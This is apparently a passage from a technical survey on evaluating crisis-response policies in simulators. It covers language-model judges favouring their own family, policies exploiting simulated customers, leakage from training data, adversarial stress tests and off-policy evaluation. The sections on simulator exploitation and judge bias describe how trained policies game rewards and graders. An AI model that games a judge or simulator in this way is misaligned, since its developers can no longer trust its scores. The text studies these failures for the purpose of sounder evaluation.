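| GPT-5-mini | 7.0 | 6.9 | 74.2 | $64.21 |
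| Qwen3-235b | 6.5 | 5.6 | 68.2 | $64.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.5 | 5.6 | 67.0 | $57.01 |

The two models from the judge's own family take the first two places, and GPT-5-mini gives itself the highest marks of all 12 models for accountability and empathy. This could be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or that of related models, or GPT-5-mini may simply apologise more. Lin and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings that would help decide between these explanations.

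Using GPT-5-mini as both router and adjudicator causes a separate problem. Severity and evidence are facts about the simulated world, but the adjudicator estimates them in the same step as it marks the statement. If GPT-5-mini overrates apologies, it may choose milder events as the router, then estimate a lower severity and give higher marks as the adjudicator, and all three errors would affect the final price.

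The model that wrote the storylines is better separated from the models being tested. It was Anthropic's, and no Claude model appears in the results because the two that Lin and colleagues tried refused to play the company's spokesperson.

The results show how the 12 models compare when the public and the judge both reflect GPT-5-mini's expectations, but they don't show how real investors would react. The judge's preferences alone are unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.1 at $68 and the lowest-scoring model at $33, but they could easily explain the 21 cents between second and third place. In the simulation, disclosure hurts the share price partly because the formula penalises a company more heavily as the evidence against it grows.

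None of the 12 models was trained in Crisis-Bench, so they had no opportunity to adapt to GPT-5-mini's tendencies. A policy could adapt to them if a developer used the benchmark as a training simulator.

### What policies learn from simulated people

The closest measurements of this effect come from customer-service and chat assistants. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to handle customers' requests by changing records in a database, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. Code calculated the reward by comparing the final database with the correct version, so the trained model could not raise its reward by impressing a judge.

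In one experiment they trained the policy under two conditions that differed only in the customer's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The customer was highly predictable at 0.1 and varied much more at 1.0. Training reward rose faster and higher with the predictable customer.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both policies at intervals during training, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On retail tasks, the policy trained with the predictable customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then declined sharply, although its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer stayed high throughout. The policy trained with the varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and ended with the higher score. This is simulator exploitation, and a model judge can't have caused it because code did the scoring. The paper shows the results only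 as curves, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

The main LOGIGEN result needs the same check. The best model completed 79.5% of the tasks in a standard customer-service benchmark, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. Many of the rival systems faced GPT-4.1 instead. The starting model completed 40.7% with the same DeepSeek customer, so training clearly helped, but some of the gain may not carry over to customers played by other models.

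In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulated user. They built four simulated users from one language model. Three were role-players, told to act like a person. The simplest had only that instruction, another began with a real user's opening message, and the third had an assigned personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on what people had actually typed to chatbots.

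They trained one assistant with each of four simulated users, then tested every assistant with all four. They also tested the assistants with a fifth simulated user, fine-tuned on later conversations, that no assistant had trained with. Two language models graded the conversations, and the scores here run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with the simplest role-player | Best of the three role-play-trained assistants | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
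|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with role-playing users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user leads the best of the other assistants by at most 1.0 point. When tested with the fine-tuned user, it leads the best of the others by 2.2 points and the assistant trained with the simplest role-player by 9.6. Part of the 2.2-point lead comes from testing the assistant with the same simulated user it trained with. The last row removes most of this advantage by using a second fine-tuned user, and the lead there is 6.0 points. However, the second user was made the same way as the first, so it may share some of its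 behaviour.

A study with 283 people gives stronger evidence. Each participant worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player had gained 20 points with that simulated user, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained version 58.1% of the time. Suh and colleagues did not have people test the assistants trained with the better role-players.

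When Suh and colleagues used a newer and larger model to role-play a user with a personality, the assistant trained with it did not improve significantly. But a larger model fine-tuned to play the user did produce a better assistant. A more capable model probably writes more fluently without becoming more like the people it represents.

Role-playing models also tend to be too easy to deal with. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people, but the same assistant completed 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the customer. With two smaller models that had no assistant training, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people. Purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 points of the rate with real people.

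Phan and colleagues' simulator, MIMESIS, learned from human conversations and from people's explanations of why they had sent each message. It was also trained to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing demands midway and refusing to clarify a request. The researchers trained assistants with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested them with nine simulated users that were new to both. Those trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, across eight environments. A more realistic training simulator can therefore produce gains that carry over to other simulators. It is less certain that the gains carry over equally well to people, though the human study by Suh and colleagues points the same way.

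### From customers to crises

The same kind of exploitation could occur in a simulated crisis. If leading models are too cooperative when they play customers, they may also be too obedient when they play residents and too trusting when they play depositors. A policy trained on them could learn to rely on a reassuring announcement alone to stop a bank run.

The size of the effect in a crisis is unknown. An assistant talks to one person for a few turns, while a crisis involves many people who influence each other and opponents who want the policy to fail. Suh and colleagues found that the gap between two of their assistants widened as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on, which suggests the effect could be larger in longer crises. The differences they found were largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and not significant in mathematics or coding. By analogy, a policy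 that writes public statements is probably affected more than one that sets reservoir releases.

### Separating the judge from the world

If a policy scores lower with a new set of language models, the cause may be a stricter judge or a less cooperative public. A developer can measure the judge's effect by rescoring the stored transcripts with a different judge. The developer can measure the effect of the simulated world by keeping the same judge and rerunning the policy with a different model playing the public. The rerun takes more computation because each conversation develops differently and must be generated again.

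In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) made both changes. They tested 25 customer-service agents, built from 14 language models by six developers, in about 3,700 conversations with simulated customers. Two Claude models and two GPT models judged the transcripts on a seven-point scale. An independent check, based mainly on the final state of a database, showed whether each agent had completed the task.

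They measured self-preference by comparing a Claude judge with a GPT judge on the same transcripts:

(Claude judge − GPT judge, on Claude agents) − (Claude judge − GPT judge, on other agents) = 0.75 points

The subtraction removes any general difference in strictness between the judges. It does not identify which judge is biased, because the same number would result if the GPT judge undervalued Claude agents. The Claude judge also did not consistently favour Claude agents. It gave its top three places to GPT agents, although the independent check ranked those agents third, seventh and ninth and put a Claude agent first.

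The bias hardly affected the overall ranking. The rank correlation between each judge's marks and the independent check was between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. When two agents' true success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the main judge ranked the worse one higher in only 0.9% of pairs, compared with 31% of closer pairs. Averaging all four judges did not change the 31% figure, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A developer can therefore use such a judge to reject a clearly worse policy, but not to choose between two good ones or decide whether a policy passes a fixed mark.

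A self-preference of 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 10. In Crisis-Bench's formula, adding 1.25 to the accountability score would move the final share price by more than the $19 calculated earlier. Nobody has measured whether GPT-5-mini has a bias this large in that benchmark.

When Bodhwani and colleagues switched the model simulating the customer from Claude to GPT-5.4 and kept the same judge, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the independent check fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. In a smaller experiment with deliberately weakened agents, the same switch lowered the average success rate from 32% to 21%. The judge did not cause that drop, because it did not decide which tasks counted as successes.

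The evidence a judge could see mattered more than its model family. Three people read 150 transcripts without knowing the outcomes. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. One group of agents ran out of steps and never completed a task, yet people rated them 4.6 out of 7 on average. A language-model judge that could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions did better. In the main set of conversations, the agent had failed in 20% of those the judge approved, compared with 40.2% overall.

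The adjudicator in Crisis-Bench is closer to the three human readers. It receives the company's statements and public events but not the private facts, so it can judge how a response looks to the public but has no basis for judging whether the company has fixed the fault. This is a sensible way to model public opinion, but it is a poor measure of whether a crisis is over.

### A crisis the policy has read about

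A crisis kept out of the simulator's training scenarios may still be in the training data of a language-model policy. In Memon and colleagues' test, for example, the Omicron wave was new to the world model. But the policy was a language model, and a recent one has probably been trained on thousands of articles about Omicron, including reports of when it peaked and how severe it was. The officials whose decisions served as the comparison had to act without that information.

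Some of this knowledge is legitimate. A policy can apply knowledge of how respiratory viruses spread to the next epidemic, as a trained epidemiologist would, but remembering that a particular wave peaked in January helps only in a replay of that wave.

Crisis-Bench uses fictional names, but its seeds include diesel trucks with software that cheats emissions tests and airbags that fire shrapnel, which closely resemble the Volkswagen and Takata scandals. A model trained on accounts of those scandals can guess which secrets will come out next. The router was trained on such accounts too, and it picks whichever event seems most plausible. The policy and the router may therefore predict similar events even if they come from different model families, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

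A quick way to check whether a policy is relying on training data about a past crisis is to show it the opening situation report and ask it to name the event and predict what follows. If it predicts the peak far better than a good forecasting model given the same report, it is probably using that training data. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it isn't, since a model can fail to name an event and still use training data about it. Telling the model to ignore that data doesn't replace the check, because the developer cannot confirm that it has done so.

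Stronger tests change the crisis itself:

| Version | What the developer changes | What a lower score suggests | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | Names, dates, places and units | The policy recognised the original event | The sequence of events may still give it away |
| Altered | One mechanism, so that the well-known response fails | The policy repeated a standard response | The new version may simply be harder |
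| Invented | The whole storyline and its causes | The policy depends on familiar cases | Writers borrow from crises they know |

A test could alter a bank run so that the situation reports show the government has too little money to honour a deposit guarantee. Announcing one would then alarm depositors, and a short bank closure would work better. A policy that announces the guarantee anyway is probably repeating what worked in cases described in its training data.

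The comparison policy could be a simple rule that uses only the bank's cash and daily withdrawals. Suppose the language model's score falls from 70 to 40 and the rule's falls from 55 to 50. The extra difficulty may explain about 5 points of the language model's 30-point drop, and memory could explain the other 25. This estimate is rough because the change may not affect both policies equally.

Disguising a crisis can also remove information that a policy should use. An epidemiologist can infer something about a town's climate and housing from its real name. The developer should add these facts to the situation report before removing the name. Otherwise, a lower score may only reflect the missing details.

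### Assigning the roles

The following design tests a policy for bank runs. The bank has 1,000 depositors with $10,000 each and holds $2 million in cash, so it fails if more than 200 of them withdraw everything. Each day the policy reads a report, chooses an intervention and writes a statement. Language models play the depositors, who decide whether to stay or withdraw.

| Role | Who fills it | Reason |
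|---|---|---|
| Policy | Model family A | |
| Scenario writer | Family B, with human editing | The policy should not face a crisis written by its own relative |
| Depositors and press in training | Family C, fine-tuned on real behaviour if records exist | Realistic people are harder to exploit |
| Depositors and press in the final test | Family D | The policy has not adapted to them |
| Withdrawals, remaining cash and cost of the rescue | Code | No judge can inflate them |
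| Clarity of the statements | Family E | The judge has no relative among the policies or the actors |
| Check on the clarity marks | People who grade a random sample without knowing who wrote it | Language-model judges can share a bias |

A developer with only four model families can use family B both to write the scenarios and to play the depositors in the final test. The judge should still come from a different family than the policy and the training actors. If family C plays the depositors in training, a policy that learns to get good responses from them may also score well with a judge from family C. Using separate families reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them, because some developers train their models on output from other developers' models.

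The main score comes from code, on the earlier scale from the existing rules (0) to perfect foresight (100). The developer compares the policy with a plan written by bank supervisors. These results are invented:

| Depositors played by | Policy | Supervisors' plan | Policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family C, as in training | 78 | 55 | 23 |
| Family D, new to the policy | 61 | 50 | 11 |

More than half of the lead disappears with the new depositors. The policy has probably adapted to family C's depositors, and the 11-point lead is the better estimate of its advantage. Code calculated every score, so a lenient judge can't explain the drop.

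The clarity marks need a separate check. Suppose a judge from family A gives the policy's statements an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the plan's 6.9, while the judge from family E gives them 7.4 and 6.9. Both judges read the same statements, so the policy's lead falls from 1.2 to 0.5 only because the judge changed.

People then grade 200 random statements from the policy and 200 from the plan. They should grade only clarity, because the GAUGE panel showed that readers are poor at telling from a conversation whether it succeeded. Family E's marks are 0.9 higher than the human ones for the policy and 0.2 higher for the plan. Subtracting these differences from the judge's averages gives 6.5 for the policy and 6.7 for the plan. If the difference between the judge's mark and the human one has a standard deviation of 1.5 across statements, each corrected average is accurate to about ±0.2 and the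 gap between them to about ±0.3. The correction removes the policy's apparent lead in clarity, which had arisen even though the judge came from an unrelated family.

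## Searching for changes that make the policy fail

Held-out crisis types, second simulators and new sets of simulated depositors test only changes that the developer thought of in advance. Economists who test a policy in rival models also choose those models in advance. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes interest-rate rules that Hinterlang and Taenzer learned in one model and then ran in eleven others. A developer can also write a program, called an adversary, that searches for damaging changes nobody has listed. The adversary alters the simulator, scores the frozen policy again, and uses the score to choose the next alteration.

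### What the adversary may change

The developer first defines the allowed changes, which fall into four groups. The returns below are for the town's original thresholds, with 50 hospital beds and ten times the usual penalty for each patient without a bed. Without any change, the return is −159.

| What changes | Example | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The virus spreads 10% faster | −235 |
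| Transition rules | Restrictions take effect a week after the order | −730 |
| Observations | The count misses 20% of infected people | −264 |
| Observations | The count arrives a week late | −730 |
| Other actors' behaviour | Residents half-follow a lockdown, so the infection rate is 0.6 instead of 0.3 | −173 |

A smaller change can do more damage than a larger one. The policy's return is −235 when the virus spreads 10% faster, but −216, a better result, when it spreads 50% faster. With the slightly faster virus, a lockdown in week 2 leaves 1,467 people infected, just below the threshold of 1,500, so the policy lifts every restriction and the hospital overflows. With the much faster virus, the count stays above 2,000 and the lockdown continues. A developer who tested only the most extreme values would miss the worse result at 10%.

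### The objective and the loop

Let C be the set of allowed changes and J(π, c) the expected return of the frozen policy π under change c. The simplest objective is to find the lowest return:

worst case = min J(π, c) over all c in C

This objective favours changes that no policy could cope with, such as a virus that fills every bed whatever the council does. An alternative is to maximise regret, the amount by which another policy π′ would have done better under the same change:

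regret = max [ J(π′, c) − J(π, c) ] over all c in C and all comparison policies π′

In *Restless and Uncertain*, Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021) use regret this way to train policies that divide limited resources among many uncertain processes. An adversary they call "nature" picks the parameters. To test a policy, the developer can compare it with a few simple rules.

The search then has five steps:

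1. Freeze the policy and write down the allowed changes.
2. Let the adversary pick a change.
3. Run the policy and the comparison policies in the changed simulator, using several random seeds.
4. Give the adversary the result, so that it can try variations on the most damaging changes.
5. Stop after a fixed number of runs, and score the worst changes again on fresh seeds.

Step 5 is needed because the lowest of many noisy scores overstates the damage, just as the highest overstates a policy's quality. The developer should also report the number of runs, because a search that finds no failure may have been too short.

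The adversary can be a grid search, a random search or another reinforcement learner. A learned adversary can also act during the scenario, for instance by delaying the case count only in the week when it matters most. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper on robot control, models simulator errors as extra forces that an adversary applies while the policy trains, whereas a test keeps the policy fixed and trains only the adversary.

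### A reporting delay in the town

Suppose the case count reaches the council a week late, and 530 people were infected in the week before the scenario begins.

| Week | Infected at start | Count the policy receives | Level chosen | Beds needed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 530 | none | 37.7 |
| 2 | 1,885 | 1,000 | none | 70.2 |
| 3 | 3,511 | 1,885 | partial | 88.0 |

The policy makes the right decision for each count it receives, but a week too late. It never orders a lockdown, and 4,399 people are infected at the end instead of 1,655.

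A fuller search can combine this delay with other changes. The adversary can choose an infection rate from 10% lower to 10% higher in steps of 1%, a count that misses 0%, 10% or 20% of cases, and a delay of zero or one week. That gives 21 × 3 × 2 = 126 versions of the town, few enough to run them all.

The worst version combines the delay, the 20% undercount and a virus that spreads 1% slower than normal, a change few people would have listed as a danger. At the start of week 3 the policy receives a count of 1,496, four short of the threshold for partial restrictions, and again does nothing. The return is −1,079. A permanent lockdown, which doesn't depend on counts, returns −120 in the same version, so the regret is 959.

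The rule with halved thresholds returns −157 in that version. Its own worst case is −225, which combines the delay, an undercount and a virus that spreads 10% faster. The adversary has to search again for each policy, because changes that make one policy fail may hardly affect another.

### From a grid to an adversary in economic models

When only two quantities are uncertain, testing a grid of their values is enough to search for changes that make the policy fail. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, trained policies that set state-level COVID-19 restrictions and federal payments to US residents. In their simulator, fitted to data from 2020, the learned policies raised national welfare, a weighted combination of deaths and economic output, by 4.7% compared with the historical interventions.

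They then varied how strongly unemployment and infection rates responded to restrictions, and scored both the learned policies and the historical interventions at every combination of the two. The learned policies still scored better for most of these combinations, but not when the responses changed strongly. This test covers only two kinds of error and leaves out others, such as delays in the data. Testing five values for each of ten quantities would require almost 10 million combinations, so larger problems need a search.

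*Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial methods to a simulated economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. The simulator is agent-based, meaning it models individual actors, and any of the rules for their behaviour may be wrong.

They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that worked well in the unchanged simulator. Small changes to the model then made the policies noticeably less effective. Agrawal's summary of the project describes this weakness as sensitivity to wrongly specified environment parameters.

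The researchers then tried several types of adversarial training, in which the policy learns while facing changes chosen to make it perform badly. According to Agrawal's summary, two schemes made the policies more robust, both to the kinds of change they had met in training and to kinds they had not.

The second result matters more for crisis policies, because a policy that improved only against the changes it had trained on might have just memorised a response to each. Improvement on other kinds of change suggests that it learned something more general, such as not relying too much on one feature of the simulated economy. But every change took place in a simulation, and the same team chose the changes for training and testing. The study is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary training produces fragile policies than that adversarial training would protect a real economy.

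*Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, reports that policies retrained against known adversaries often fail against new ones, and that such training can be unstable and reduce performance. These results mostly concern disturbances to what a policy observes, so they do not directly contradict the macroeconomic study, but they make it important to test a retrained policy against an adversary it has never faced.

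### Two remedies and their price

Domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn settings, to perform well on average across them. Muratore and colleagues used it for their ball and pole experiments. A simulator's built-in randomness can have a similar effect. In *Dynamic Noises Of Multi-agent Environments Can Improve Generalization*, Akrout, Feriani and McLeod (2022) compared policies for an epidemic simulated with equations and with individual agents. The random variation in the agent-based version raised the average reward and helped the policies generalise.

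Adversarial training concentrates on the versions of the simulator in which the current policy does worst. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* combines this with sampling from a collection of simulators, choosing more often those in which the policy does badly.

Both remedies can make a policy worse in ordinary conditions. In the town, this is easiest to see when the penalty for restrictions is four times as large. The worst cases below come from the same 126 versions.

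| Rule | Return with no changes | Worst return in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | −279 | −1,083 |
| Halved thresholds | −298 | −345 |
| Permanent lockdown | −390 | −393 |

Adversarial training would favour the halved thresholds because they have the best worst case. They do 19 points worse than the original thresholds when nothing goes wrong, but 738 points better in the version that is worst for the original thresholds. Under domain randomisation, the choice depends on how often that version is drawn. If all the other draws are unchanged scenarios, the halved thresholds have the better average only when that version makes up more than about 2.5% of draws. A developer who includes delays but makes them very rare may therefore get a policy that doesn't account for them.

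Caution can also be the wrong response to an inaccurate simulator. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) trained trading policies in a simulated stock market, then tested them on 1,000 new simulated paths and on the real S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The real market was more rewarding than the simulator, so policies suited to the simulator invested too little. Robust training made them even more cautious, so it could not correct this mistake, but it did control their risk in the real market, including peak-to-trough losses. Similarly, a crisis policy trained against severe viruses could impose long restrictions when it faces a mild one.

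### Finding the simulator errors that matter

Instead of making the policy tolerate errors, a developer can try to correct the errors that policies are most likely to exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, reverse the usual search. Their adversary is a policy that looks for the largest difference between its return in reality and its return in a learned simulator. The simulator learns to make that difference small:

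min over simulators, max over policies, of | J_real(π) − J_sim(π) |

Searching every policy directly would be too expensive, so they use a critic, a neural network that learns to distinguish real next situations from simulated ones. The critic's score is high where the simulator predicts badly. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The critic estimates the simulator's error for each situation and action.
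2. A data-collecting policy earns a reward for reaching situations where that error is high.
3. The real system shows what actually happens there.
4. The simulator trains on the new data, and the critic looks for the errors that remain.

Dann and colleagues prove that this reward leads towards errors that could matter. With δ again as the discount, the difference between the real and simulated return of any policy is at most

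δ · L · E

E is the largest total of discounted one-step errors that any policy can accumulate. L limits how much the expected future return can change when the next situation changes by one unit. If a policy that seeks out errors finds few of them, no policy can gain much from exploiting the simulator. The guarantee assumes that small changes in the situation have limited effects on future return, which may be a poor assumption when a hospital is almost full or a bank has almost run out of money.

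In a simple test of this cycle, an agent has to cross a plane through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushes it down. Random movement rarely reaches the gap, so the first simulator predicts the wind badly. The critic gives the area a high error score, so the next rounds collect data there and the simulator learns to predict the wind.

Dann and colleagues then tested the method on five harder control tasks. The initial data contained few examples of situations with abrupt effects, such as a foot hitting the ground. Compared with ordinary training to predict the data, their method reduced the error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error also fell in four of the tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, although the error in situations with abrupt effects fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The ordinary simulators were trained only on the initial,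 biased data, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data their method used rather than from the critic.

In a second experiment, both methods had 1 million steps in the target environment to collect data. The comparison method collected its data with a policy that pursued the task's normal reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator. Policies from the critic-guided simulators came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those from the comparison simulators failed in three. The target environment, which stood in for the real world, was itself a physics simulator, but the result supports collecting data where policies could exploit the learned simulator's errors.

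Step 3 is the obstacle for crisis policies because it requires experiments on the real system. A developer could still use the method to correct a fast world model against a slower, more detailed simulator, but the world model would inherit that simulator's errors.

### After a repair

Like a crisis type, a change no longer counts as held-out once the developer has used it to train, choose or repair the policy. Suppose the developer discovers that a reporting delay makes the policy fail, adds delays to the training scenarios and finds that the new policy handles them. This shows that the repair worked on delays, but it gives little information about whether the policy can handle undercounting or residents who ignore a lockdown.

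The same applies to repairs of the simulator, since data collected to correct an error can't provide an independent test of the correction.

A developer can set aside some changes at the start for testing the final policy. For example, the training adversary might control infection rates and reporting delays, while a second adversary controls undercounting and compliance. The second adversary runs only after the developer has chosen the final policy. Its changes should be of a different kind from those used in training, because a two-week delay is hardly new to a policy trained on delays of one and three weeks.

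### Keeping the adversary plausible

An adversary that can change the simulator without limits can make any policy fail. It could add a virus that infects everyone in a day, or make every resident do the opposite of what the council orders. Failure in such a world is a poor reason to reject a policy, so the developer needs to set limits before the search and justify them with evidence.

Published estimates can limit how far the search changes parameters, and past reporting delays can limit how far it changes observations. For transition rules, it is useful to require that the changed simulator still reproduce the historical record about as well as the original. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes) builds a similar restriction into training. It trains an adversarial world model to lower the policy's return while still predicting the recorded data accurately. The model can therefore be most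 pessimistic about situations that the data do not cover.

The search should also limit the motives of other actors. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple adversarial search makes agents in cooperative tasks sabotage themselves. Its method requires the agents to stay rational. In a simulated bank run, depositors could then withdraw their savings because they fear a loss, but they couldn't throw them away just to make the policy fail. Real people aren't always rational, so the developer should also allow irrational behaviour seen in past crises.

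Another check is whether any policy could succeed. *Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* looks for training worlds that are difficult but solvable. The worst version of the town passes this check, because a permanent lockdown keeps the number of patients within the hospital's 50 beds.

People may still disagree about where to set the limits, so the developer should publish the worst return under several of them. These figures are for the town with its original penalties for restrictions:

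| Limits on the adversary | Original thresholds | Halved thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | −159 | −118 |
| Infection rate within 5%, up to 10% of cases missed, no delay | −183 | −122 |
| Infection rate within 10%, up to 20% of cases missed, no delay | −356 | −127 |
| The same, with a delay of up to one week | −1,079 | −225 |

A reader who thinks a one-week delay is impossible can stop at the third row, where the original thresholds already do much worse. If the town's records show that counts often arrive a week late, the fourth row is the relevant one. The developer should give the source of each limit, the number of runs and the exact change behind each worst score next to the table, so that someone who knows the local reporting system can judge whether that change could happen.

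## Checking the simulator and the policy against real crises

Tests that use held-out crisis types, second simulators or adversaries all compare one simulated outcome with another, but records of real crises can provide outside evidence. Developers use these records to check whether a simulator reproduces what happened and to compare a policy's decisions with those of the officials in charge. Both uses are limited because the records contain only the results of interventions that officials chose, and a new policy can improve on those results only by choosing different interventions.

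### What a good fit to the past leaves open

The usual check on a simulator is a historical back-test:

1. Pick a date during a past crisis and fit the simulator only to data from before it.
2. Feed in the interventions that officials ordered after that date.
3. Compare the predicted outcomes with the recorded ones.
4. Move the date forward and repeat.

Fitting the simulator to the whole record first makes this a much weaker test, because none of the data are held out.

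Even a simulator that passes a proper back-test can misjudge a new policy. Suppose the town has records of one real epidemic, during which the council locked down once. The original simulator and the earlier variant, in which residents tire of a second lockdown, give the same predictions for that whole epidemic, so the back-test cannot show which is more accurate. Their predictions differ only for rules that lock down more than once, such as the one with halved thresholds.

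The reasons behind past decisions can also bias a simulator that learns from data. Officials usually tighten restrictions when an outbreak is getting worse, so strict measures appear in the record next to rising case counts. A model without information about why officials acted may learn that lockdowns do little, or even that they make an outbreak worse.

Another problem is that people adjust to the policy itself. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic forecasting in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. Statistical relationships in past data partly reflect how people responded to the policy then in force, so they may no longer hold when a new policy changes people's expectations and behaviour. For example, past bank runs might show that guaranteeing deposits calms depositors at little expense. But if a government promised to guarantee deposits in every future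 run, banks might take more risks, and the same guarantee would then cost far more.

In *Policy4OOD*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model of the US opioid crisis on monthly data from 48 states between 2019 and 2024, including overdose deaths, economic conditions and the text of state laws. They used it to estimate what other laws would have done and to search for the combination of laws with the fewest predicted deaths. They report that including the content of laws and the links between neighbouring states makes the forecasts more accurate. But accurate forecasts under the laws that states passed are only indirect evidence of how well the model predicts the effects of combinations that no state has tried.

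Ma and colleagues describe a case of changing behaviour in which limits on prescribing have coincided with less harm from prescription drugs and more exposure to illicit opioids, which carry a higher risk of overdose. A search that set prescribing limits stricter than any in the data would depend on the model's untested estimate of how many more people would switch to illicit opioids.

### Reweighting the record

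Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return directly from past decisions, without a simulator. Its simplest form gives more weight to recorded crises in which officials happened to act as the new policy would. Let π₀ be the policy that past officials followed, and let π(a | s) be the probability that a policy picks action a in situation s. For n recorded crises with returns G₁ to Gₙ, the estimate is

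J(π) ≈ (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ

wᵢ = the product, over all decisions in crisis i, of π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

Suppose 100 similar towns each made one decision during an outbreak. Officials chose at random, imposing no restrictions in 80 towns and partial restrictions in 20, so π₀ is 0.8 for no restrictions and 0.2 for partial ones. The average return was −200 in the unrestricted towns and −150 in the others. For a policy that always imposes partial restrictions, the formula's weight is 0 for each of the 80 unrestricted towns and 1/0.2 = 5 for each of the other 20. The estimate is 20 × 5 × (−150) / 100 = −150, which is correct.

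A policy that always locks down would never have made either of the recorded choices, so every town has a weight of 0 and the estimated return is 0. Because all real returns here are negative, the formula gives its best possible score to a policy for which there are no data. For the same reason, a policy that locks down half the time and imposes partial restrictions the other half gets an estimate of −75, twice as good as partial restrictions alone. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. For the permanent lockdown it gives 0/0, which makes the failure obvious.

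The formula is valid only if past officials had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take. When that chance is small, the estimate is correct on average but very unstable. If one town in 100 had locked down, its weight would be 100 and the estimate for the lockdown policy would equal that town's return.

Longer crises make this worse because the weights multiply. Iannucci and colleagues divide England's epidemic into 30 decisions. If officials had a 50% chance of agreeing with a new policy at each one, the chance of agreeing on all 30 would be about one in a billion. The developer also has to estimate π₀, because officials do not publish the probabilities behind their decisions. That estimate will be wrong if officials acted on information missing from the record.

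A world model trained on past decisions has the same gap in its data, but it fills the gap with a prediction. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this the action-coverage gap and treat it as a problem of off-policy evaluation, because the data support the model's predictions only where the new and old policies overlap. Computing the weights can therefore be useful even when the developer prefers a simulator, because if nearly all of them are zero, the simulator's score for the new policy rests on extrapolation.

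### Two comparisons with governments

*A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations* (Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) trained a policy on COVID-19 data from 186 countries. Each week the policy picks one of three lockdown levels and one of three travel restriction levels. Over 100 weeks, it reached a cumulative reward of about 12.5% of the population, compared with 9.5% for governments.

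Abdollahi and colleagues ran parallel simulations from the same real starting points, one with the governments' decisions and one with the policy's, so they were not comparing two real outcomes. They do not explain what produced the outcomes of actions that a government did not take, although the difference between the simulations depends entirely on it.

The reward is also hard to interpret. It gives 2 points for each unit fall in infections, 1 for each unit fall in deaths and 1 for each unit rise in recoveries. If "infections" means people who are currently infected, the policy loses 2 points when someone catches the virus and gains 3 when they recover. Each person who recovers therefore adds 1 point overall, so an epidemic that infects more people could produce a higher total. If "infections" means all confirmed cases so far, each person who recovers subtracts 1 point overall, and the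 totals could hardly be positive. The paper's description fits either meaning, so the 3-point lead can't be read as 3% fewer infections.

The policy never ordered a strict lockdown, which is surprising because the reward does not penalise restrictions. It may have learned from the record that strict lockdowns go with worsening outbreaks, which is the confusion of cause and effect described above. The policy suspended flights in 98% of its decisions and varied little apart from whether it restricted gatherings. A fixed rule that always suspended flights would therefore have been an obvious comparison, but the only comparison reported is with governments.

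Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their policy learned from complete historical data, while officials faced a new disease and had many more options and constraints than the model includes. They also warn that the second stage of the study may be circular, because a policy trained in a set of epidemic equations may learn the simulation's artefacts. In that stage they compared the policy's performance early and late in training on the same equations, so the improvement was measured only within the simulation.

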